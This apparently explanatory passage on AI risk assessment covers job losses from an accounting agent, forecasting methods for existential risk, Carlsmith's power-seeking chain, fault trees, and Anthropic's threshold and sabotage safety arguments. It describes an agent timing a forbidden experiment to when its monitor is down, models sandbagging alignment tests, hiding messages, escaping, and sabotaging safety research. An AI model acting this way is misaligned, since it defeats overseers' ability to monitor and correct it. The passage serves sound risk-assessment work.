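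Critics can also point to people who have power without working. Retired people vote, own shares and defend their pensions effectively, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil. But Dynan and colleagues note that American pensions are politically safe largely because voters think retired people earned them through work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still depends on its workers. Neither case shows what would happen in a country where hardly anyone's work had ever been needed, though both suggest that strong institutions and widely shared ownership could help.

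Another objection is that gradual change leaves time to respond, because voters who see their influence shrinking can tax AI companies or restrict what AI may do. Dynan and colleagues warn that if income flows mainly to wealthy owners of capital, waiting for proof may allow those owners to become strong enough to block a response. They add that much of the debate about Chinese imports came only after the damage was deeply entrenched. Democracies have reversed concentrations of wealth before, but when employers and armies still needed large numbers of people.

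Some critics expect AI to solve the problem, because a well-behaved AI could warn its user and act in the user's interests. That would help people who can afford a capable system, but the competition in the second step would remain, since an AI that faithfully serves a company's owners may advise them to replace their staff.

The evidence supports the argument's early steps much better than its later ones. AI already substitutes for some work, and economists expect labour's share of income to fall. Nobody has shown that a fall of a given size makes a democracy less responsive, or where the point of no return would be. An assessor can at least track labour's share of income and the share of government revenue that comes from wages, because both should fall early if the argument is right.

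### What one company can estimate

The maker of the accounting agent can estimate its direct effect fairly well. The 1.5 million bookkeepers in the example together earn $67.5 billion a year. The agent saves half the time on 40 per cent of their work, which is worth $13.5 billion a year before subtracting the cost of the agent. If the countries where it is sold have a combined GDP of $40 trillion, Acemoglu's formula gives a productivity gain of about 0.03 per cent. (These figures, and those below, are illustrative.) That is a twentieth of his estimate for all AI, but far too small to see in national statistics.

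The company can estimate the lost tax revenue in a similar way. The average tax rate for American households is 20.6 per cent, and Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of 15 per cent for capital. At those rates, governments would lose about $450 million a year if the whole $8.1 billion in lost wages became profit. Unemployment benefits would add to the cost, and new jobs for the bookkeepers would reduce it.

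The 3 million people in the national scenarios are all out of work at one time, whereas the 180,000 jobs disappear over five years, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If 60,000 of those jobs end in dismissal, an average of 12,000 people lose their jobs each year. If each takes a year to find another, about 12,000 are out of work at any time because of the agent, or 0.4 per cent of the 3 million. Trainees whom firms never hired would add to this number.

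It is much harder to estimate one developer's share of any economy-wide harm. Suppose a second company sells an identical agent that also handles 40 per cent of bookkeeping. Working separately, each company assumes that lower fees will increase the total amount of bookkeeping by 10 per cent and predicts 180,000 lost jobs, which adds up to 360,000. But if the two agents together increase bookkeeping by only 10 per cent, the real loss is 510,000. The combined estimate is 150,000 too low because both companies counted the same new work as offsetting their own job losses.

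If each company instead argues that its rival would have replaced the bookkeepers anyway, none of their estimates will include the job losses. A company that makes this argument should say how much later the rival would have launched its agent. If the rival would have launched eight months later, the company's launch brings the job losses forward by eight months, which still gives bookkeepers and governments less time to prepare.

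It can be hard to tell whether AI caused even a single job loss. Dynan and colleagues warn that administrators of a wage insurance scheme for people displaced by AI would struggle to tell them from people displaced by something else. The company therefore shouldn't claim to know exactly how much unemployment it causes. It can publish the numbers that only it has: how much work the agent does, how much time it saves and what customers do with that time. A statistical office could then combine them with figures from other developers, which no company can do alone.

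How customers use the time matters because the company has some influence over it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends the essay mainly for its remedies. In the essay, Amodei suggests steering businesses towards using AI to do more with the same staff, instead of the same with fewer. Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette that appeals to individual companies can matter a little but will not overcome their wish to produce at the lowest cost. The company could measure the effect in a trial that gives accounting firms different sales advice, then compares how many in each group took on new clients and how many cut jobs.

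The company cannot put a believable dollar value on the agent's machine-learning experiments, but it can measure how much the experiments speed up its own work. If they cut the time between versions from twelve months to nine, then in three years the company will release four new versions instead of three. It should report this speedup separately from the bookkeeping figures, because a small gain in productivity this year could otherwise hide a much larger change in how fast AI improves.

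## Estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe

Economists who forecast job losses can look at how earlier technologies affected employment. There is no such record for human extinction, so a probability for it is a degree of belief. A person who puts the chance at 5 per cent thinks it about as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a bag of 20. No experiment can show that the right answer was 2 per cent or 10 per cent instead.

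Most published estimates come from asking experts or skilled forecasters directly. Others come from splitting the catastrophe into steps and estimating the probability of each, or from a formal model of how the harm would happen. The models also depend on judgement, but outsiders can see which judgements produced the answer.

### Surveys and the Delphi technique

The simplest method is to send many experts the same question and report the median answer. This is inexpensive, but the people who reply may be the ones who worry most about AI, and the answers can depend heavily on the wording. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that when researchers asked members of the public for odds ("1 in how many?") instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 5 per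 cent into 1 in 20 million. The effect on experts is probably smaller because they have usually thought about the question before, but nobody in the discussion could say how much smaller.

The Delphi technique tries to get more out of a smaller group. It works like this:

1. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator shows the whole group the answers and reasons, without names.
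3. The experts revise their estimates, and the facilitator repeats the process for another round or two.

When experts share their reasons anonymously, it is harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and an expert can learn of something they had overlooked. A 2026 study of 24 AI risks used three rounds of this process, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

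The Delphi method works best when each expert knows something the others don't. Suppose five experts start with estimates of 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40 per cent, then move to 3, 4, 5, 8 and 15 per cent after seeing each other's answers. The group now looks much more certain, but if nobody shared new evidence, their agreement is very weak evidence that the new estimates are accurate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

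The best-known attempt to improve on surveys is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. The institute paid prizes for good arguments.

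The institute also had to reward accuracy, but the outcome won't be known until 2100, and nobody could be paid if humanity went extinct. It used reciprocal scoring, in which people earn more if they correctly predict what the other participants will forecast. This was meant to make participants think hard about the question, as the best way to predict other people's considered answers. Knowing the other participants also helps, however. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small social group.

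The table shows the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10 per cent of people die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
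| AI extinction by 2100, top fifth in reciprocal scoring | 0.24% | 0.088% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving 0.25 per cent or less and another quarter giving 12 per cent or more. Four months of argument changed the forecasts very little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they would not soon be proved wrong.

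The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the short-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts at 8.6 per cent. Across four such tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent.

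The experts' record on AI progress does not show that they are right about extinction too. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated extinction risk on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Most of the gap therefore remains when both groups assume that AGI arrives. They disagree about what happens after that, and mathematics contests are poor evidence about it. The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk.

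Forecasts of AI progress have since improved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low. Being able to forecast progress helps in estimating when powerful AI will arrive, but hardly helps in estimating what it would do.

A different set of experts might also have given a quite different median. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out.

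### Newer panels

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap shows how far apart informed people can be and does not measure typical opinion.

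The most recent figures come from the institute's regular panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave these chances of an AI catastrophe, which again means the death of more than 10 per cent of people within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
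|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, so AI accounts for most of the danger they foresee. In 2022, a panel of different experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 12 per cent without assuming rapid progress. Because the panels differ, the comparison is only weak evidence that expert concern is falling, but it is no evidence that concern is rising.

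The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Here the median superforecaster was more pessimistic than the experts, giving a probability of 70 per cent against their 62. In 2022, superforecasters evidently expected AI to do some harm but doubted that it would grow to the size of a catastrophe.

Even a careful panel can produce a misleading number. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that, for one earlier question, panellists predicted what percentage of panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid", but the write-up presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20 per cent of panellists to call it rapid, and the results would record this as a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress.

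Most of these questions are also about something other than existential risk. Some are about the death of a tenth of humanity, from which the species could recover, and those about extinction do not cover permanent disempowerment.

### Carlsmith's chain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe and shows the reasoning behind its probability estimate. It considers AI systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Such a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

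The argument has six steps, all by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
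| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The running total comes from the ordinary rule for several things all happening:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The assessor estimates the probability of step 5 given A, which means picturing a future in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Step 5 is more likely in that future than in one picked at random, where it would be very unlikely.

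Carlsmith called the estimate of about 5 per cent unstable, and by May 2022 had raised it to over 10 per cent. This is unsurprising because the estimate multiplies several probabilities, which magnifies small changes in each. Five steps at 50 per cent each give a total of about 3 per cent, while five at 70 per cent give 17 per cent and five at 90 per cent give 59 per cent. Hardly anyone can confidently say whether a claim about AI in 2060 is 50 or 70 per cent likely, so one should expect the total to be uncertain by at least a factor of about five.

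The chain is more useful for showing where people disagree. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the claim that very different goals would all lead an AI to seek power, and that the leading defences don't establish one. A reader who found this convincing might cut step 3 from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, which would lower the total to 1.3 per cent. A cut to zero would go too far, because the paper criticises the arguments for the claim, which could still be true even if those arguments fail.

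Step 5 depends on whether people correct their mistakes in time, which Carlsmith thinks they might well do. A frightening incident could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems, and countries have held back from human cloning largely for ethical reasons. But correction takes time, and Carlsmith warns that people would have less time if AI development were increasingly automated.

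The accounting agent's machine-learning experiments could affect step 5. If agents of this kind, across the whole industry, raised the probability of that step from 40 to 50 per cent, Carlsmith's total would rise from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. The figures are illustrative, and the agent's maker would be responsible for only part of the increase, but the company can at least see which step its product affects and look for evidence about it.

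### How a chain can mislead

Splitting an event into many steps tends to make it look less likely. People are reluctant to give any uncertain claim 95 or 98 per cent, and each concession to the opposing view lowers the product. If an assessor would give a step 70 per cent as a whole, but splits it into three parts that each sound "quite likely" and gives each 80 per cent, the estimate for the step falls to 51 per cent.

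Carlsmith also warns that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having come true. An assessor who thinks step 3 is improbable may carry the same optimism into steps 4 and 5, even though those estimates should assume that step 3 has happened. If building safe systems had turned out to be very hard, that would be a reason to expect more failures later.

A short chain can lead to the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high, because a vivid story can hide several doubtful assumptions in one step. A simple check is to estimate the probability of the whole event directly before multiplying anything, and then to redo the chain with the steps divided differently. If the answers are 2, 5 and 20 per cent, the assessor should report that range rather than choose the estimate that is presented most neatly.

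A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's leaves out the deliberate use of AI to kill or seize power, and the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If three routes have probabilities of 5, 3 and 2 per cent, the chance of at least one occurring is 10 per cent if they never occur together, 9.7 per cent if they are independent, and 5 per cent if the two less likely ones occur only when the most likely one does. In every case, the probability of a single route is a lower bound on the total.

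The assessor may also be unsure about the probabilities themselves. Bates carries this uncertainty through a chain of probabilities in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and gets a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, and the assessor has no idea which. The product could be 1 per cent, 9 per cent (in two ways) or 81 per cent, so the median is 9 per cent and the mean is 25 per cent. Someone who has to act before finding out which case is true faces a 25 per cent chance of disaster, so the mean is the correct number for that decision, even though Bates is right that we probably live in one of the safer worlds. The gap between the median and the mean is mainly a reason to find out more about the steps.

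### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

For decades, engineers have estimated the chances of accidents that have never happened before. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, the first large use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure and works forwards, branching each time a safeguard succeeds or fails. Carlsmith's argument resembles a single branch of an event tree.

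A fault tree joins causes with two kinds of gate. At an AND gate, every cause has to happen, so the probability of the outcome is the product of the causes' probabilities. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the probability is one minus the chance that none of them happens.

Suppose the accident is that the accounting agent runs a forbidden experiment and nobody notices for a day. (All the figures are illustrative.) The agent has a 2 per cent chance of starting such an experiment in a given year. Staff fail to notice if the log monitor misses it (a 10 per cent chance) or if nobody reads the monitor's alarm (a 5 per cent chance). The chance that at least one of these safeguards fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5 per cent. The chance of the accident is therefore 0.02 × 0.145, or about 0.3 per cent a year.

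That calculation assumes the agent is no more likely to run the experiment when the monitor is down, just as a pump is no more likely to break when its alarm is off. But an agent trying to run the experiment might wait until the monitor was down. If it always managed this, the chance of the accident would be the full 2 per cent, about seven times higher. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that ordinary fault trees fit AI poorly partly for this reason, since the system can discover and exploit new ways for its safeguards to fail. Engineers also can't take a neural network apart and look up the failure rate of each component.

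Their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's name for this approach, therefore drops precise probabilities. Assessors place each risk in one band for likelihood and another for severity, with each band covering roughly a factor of ten or more. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. "Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000" is a modest claim, but specific enough for two assessors to argue about. The bands do not make up for missing evidence, and a worried assessor and a relaxed one could still end up several bands apart.

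A Bayesian network is better at handling causes that depend on one another. It is a diagram of linked events, with a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that influence it. A major advantage is that analysts can use new evidence about one event to update probabilities consistently across the network.

A simple example is a network with only two events. The company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its agent is disposed to evade oversight. It sets a trap, such as an unlocked log file. An evasive agent would alter the file in 60 per cent of trials, and a harmless one would do so by accident in 5 per cent. If the agent alters the file, the chance that it is evasive rises to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.045), or 57 per cent. If it leaves the file alone, the chance falls only to about 4.5 per cent. Passing the test is therefore much weaker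 evidence than failing it, and weaker still if the agent can recognise a trap.

Larger networks soon become unwieldy. An event with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 1,024 rows, each of which someone must fill in. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent an agent whose experiments produce a better agent. Some contributors to the workshop paper have used a network to set risk limits for AI-enabled cyberattacks, where there is at least some data.

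Forecasters can also use a network to work out which questions to ask. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and came up with 75 questions about nearer events whose answers would change people's estimates of AI risk. This seems a good use of experts' time, because everyone can see the answers within a few years.

### SaferAI's method

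The most developed quantitative method comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the risk, by attacker, target and method.
2. Split each scenario into quantities: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
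3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose evidence of what AI adds, such as scores on a test of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Splitting a scenario into its component quantities shows how increases in each one multiply. In an invented example without AI, 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $500,000, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. With AI, 120 groups make 20 attempts each and 3 per cent succeed. The expected damage rises to $36 million, 3.6 times as much, although no single component has more than doubled.

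The experts give a range and a most likely value for each quantity. They follow the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method in which people answer privately, discuss their estimates, and then answer again. Thousands of times, a computer then draws a random value for each quantity from its range and calculates the resulting damage. If the damage exceeds $100 million in 500 out of 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of exceeding that amount is 5 per cent.

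Few experts understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack, so SaferAI has also tried using language models in their place. The workshop paper calls the results promising but warns of the same circularity that affects job exposure scores assigned by AI.

Murray and colleagues have tested the method thoroughly only on cyberattacks, where the harm is financial. They designed it to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well, but do not claim that it works for slow, diffuse risks such as labour market disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is a simpler exercise for biological risk. It asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change it. The experts thought some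 abilities would raise the risk substantially.

These harms are serious, but they are many steps short of extinction. An assessor using such a model to estimate existential risk has to add the missing steps, which have the least data.

### What the modellers have not solved

In their paper, Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts. They cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control, and they are frank about how much remains unsolved.

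Most current models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. The error can be large. Five independent steps at 50 per cent each have a 3 per cent chance of all happening, but if one underlying ability decides all five, the chance is 50 per cent. Modelling the connections is laborious, because 5 quantities have 10 pairs and 10 have 45. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best protection is to build the scenario first, so that its logic shows which quantities depend on which. People often estimate whatever they have data on instead.

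Another weakness is that a model includes only the scenarios somebody chose, so its total may be a lower bound. Such a total is acceptable for comparing safeguards, but using it to declare a system safe is dangerous. The models are also mostly static. Attackers change tactics, defenders respond, and a new AI model can make last year's estimates useless, so workshop participants wanted updates whenever important evidence changes, not just once a year.

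The hardest problem is validation. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing the parts of the risk model separately. For example, a trial might measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a task, and the modellers could compare the result with their experts' predictions. This would catch some bad estimates, but it can't test the steps by which a large disaster would become a permanent one.

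### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that all of them fail for existential risk from AI.

We cannot estimate the probability of human extinction caused by AI from past cases because nothing like it has happened. Theory can sometimes substitute for past cases. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency varies with size. No comparable theory connects small AI accidents to the loss of control over a superhuman system. Estimates therefore rely on personal judgement, and those in the persuasion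 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good track record is not enough to make a forecaster's estimates of rare events trustworthy. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. This forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. One of these rules, the logarithmic score, also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so a cautious forecaster has good reason to round up.

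They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a reason they could accept, and that a stranger's hunch does not qualify. They do not object to forecasts as research, and they accept that companies may find forecasts useful.

Much of this is convincing. Nobody should treat 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent as a measurement, and a law that came into force when a survey median passed 5 per cent would be absurd. But policymakers who ignore the numbers still have to judge the risk. Carlsmith observes that people's actions express bets about the future even if they never make a forecast. A government that decides whether a company may release a powerful model is betting on whether the risk is small enough. Englander argues in a comment on the essay that if the forecasts are too poor to show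 that a restriction is needed, they are also too poor to show that it isn't. Englander would prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numerical estimates also make people accountable. A forecaster who gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a mathematics gold medal can be shown to have misjudged something, whereas a claim like "AI could pose a serious risk" can never turn out wrong. Forecasts of the early steps of a catastrophe can be checked in this way, but not forecasts of the last step.

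Rough estimates are also useful for ranking options, even when nobody trusts their size. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may produce very different estimates of the expected damage but the same best safeguard. If one safeguard would cut the risk from the agent's experiments by 30 per cent and another, at the same cost, by 10 per cent, the first is better whether the risk is 20 per cent or 0.12 per cent. In the persuasion tournament, for example, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 between efforts to reduce existential risks, despite their disagreement.

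The ranking can fail if people disagree about how a disaster would happen, because a safeguard against a rogue agent does little against a terrorist. It also fails when the alternative doesn't reduce the same risk. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI when they had $50 billion to divide from scratch. If the accounting company has to choose between supervising its agent's experiments and paying to retrain bookkeepers, it matters a great deal whether the probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent or 0.12 per cent.

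## How companies use thresholds and safety arguments for existential risk

A company with a new model to release cannot wait for experts to agree whether the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20 per cent or 0.12 per cent. The leading AI companies therefore ask something narrower: could this model do a thing that a catastrophe would require? Their method has four steps:

1. Name a risk pathway, a step-by-step account of how the model could contribute to a catastrophe.
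2. Find an ability that the pathway depends on, and set a capability threshold, a level of that ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision.
3. Test whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. Make a safety argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low in the setting where the model will run.

A company's safety argument changes as its models improve. While a model lacks a dangerous capability, the company only has to show that the capability is absent. Once the model has it, the company must show that its safeguards will work, which is harder because safeguards can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

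A laboratory can test an AI model's abilities but not the probability of extinction. A company can complete all four steps and still not know whether the remaining risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. One concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on goals its developers did not intend and would object to. For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do itself and a more demanding standard that it recommends for every leading developer.

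| Threshold | What the AI can do | Anthropic's plan | Recommended standard: a strong argument that... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
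| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same holds for well-funded, skilled attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports | AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
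| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, regular alignment assessments, better attempts to break its own safeguards | Neither hostile states, nor malicious insiders up to the chief executive, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard for known weapons and for misaligned AI, though it gives no guarantee. Its commitment is weakest for automated research, which could bring on all the other threats. There, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

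The policy contains no list of tests or pass marks. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It later stopped listing the exact controls for future models, which it had found too rigid. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and it thinks outside bodies should eventually judge these arguments, but for now each company judges its own.

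### The automated-research threshold

The automated-research threshold covers any field in which sudden progress could upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which is probably the field its models are best at and is easier to measure. The company will consider the threshold met in either of two cases.

In the first case, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. A model that could do everything except choose which experiments are worth running would not qualify.

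In the second case, AI progress doubles in speed. Anthropic measures progress by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. The effective scaleup is 3 × 3, or 9. Two such years give 9 × 9, so a developer progressing at double speed would achieve an 81-fold scaleup in one year.

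The doubling also has to meet several conditions:

- Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

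Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to double the speed of progress, because research also needs computing power and time. If the speed of progress rose only with the square root of research labour, for example, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double it.

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress from slowing, because the trend might simply continue at the same speed. This applies even if progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, which means AI is doubling the rate. The decision makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but it doesn't cover the danger that people could lose track of research that AI mostly does itself, even if the research never speeds up.

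### The sabotage argument of February 2026

Anthropic applies the policy in its Risk Reports, which grew out of a trial run in October 2025. In that trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be very low but not fully negligible. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such an argument works.

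It begins with a threat. An AI model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 10 per cent, such sabotage would raise it to 15 per cent. A 1 in 1,000 chance of the sabotage would then add 1 in 20,000 to the risk of catastrophe. (These figures are illustrative, and Anthropic gives none of its own for the chance of sabotage.)

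Anthropic says serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not do complex technical work reliably and people reviewed everything they did, but highly plausible if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the chapter, was between these two situations. The company used it heavily for coding and generating data, sometimes with no person operating it, but it was not fully reliable on tasks that would take a specialist hours.

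The argument that this model was safe depends on four claims. The last column of the table gives one way each could fail.

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| There was little reason to expect dangerous goals | Experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers find it to make a subtly misaligned model on purpose | A new training method breaks the pattern |
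| The model has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently | An alignment assessment before release | The model behaves well only because it is being assessed |
| The model could not have undermined that assessment | Its unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its skill at sabotage and at hiding messages, and studies of its internal workings | The model does badly on purpose in those tests |
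| It has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, or to complete very long tasks | Further ability tests | The same |

The second claim provides little assurance without the third, because a model that could fool the assessment would also pass it. The third and fourth rely partly on tests of the same model, so one hidden fault, such as the model deliberately doing badly on tests, could weaken several claims at once. Studies of the model's internal workings help because they don't depend only on its behavior, but Anthropic calls them exploratory.

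Anthropic next discusses safeguards, mainly monitoring and computer security, and then applies the argument to eight pathways to harm. Within the company, a model might do poor work on safety research in general, undermine particular safety projects, hide flaws in code that would help later models, corrupt their training data, or keep running without permission. It might also escape and operate independently, undermine research at another AI developer, or distort decisions in a major government.

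The overall rating was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic attached no number to it, so two people could accept all four claims and still disagree about what the rating means.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the chapter of Anthropic's risk report on automated research, where Anthropic had rated the risk "very low". METR accepted the rating, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the evidence does not establish it. One weakness was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no (METR, 2026). A bad argument for a correct rating does no harm at first, but the company may reuse the argument for its next model, when the rating may be wrong.

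### What the August 2026 report changed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), written for a more capable model called Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic's full *Risk Report* (August 2026) rebuilt the sabotage argument under a new title, "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known only as Model 2, and has eight main claims instead of four.

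The new argument divides misalignment into what Anthropic already knows about, what it has missed that would show up in many situations, and what it has missed that appears only in particular ones. The risk from each is:

Risk = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The formula still shows where the argument is fragile. Anthropic considers widespread hidden misalignment very unlikely and thinks safeguards would be somewhat likely to limit the harm if it existed. Mowshowitz objects that such misalignment would already have escaped detection, so the safeguards would probably have missed it too.

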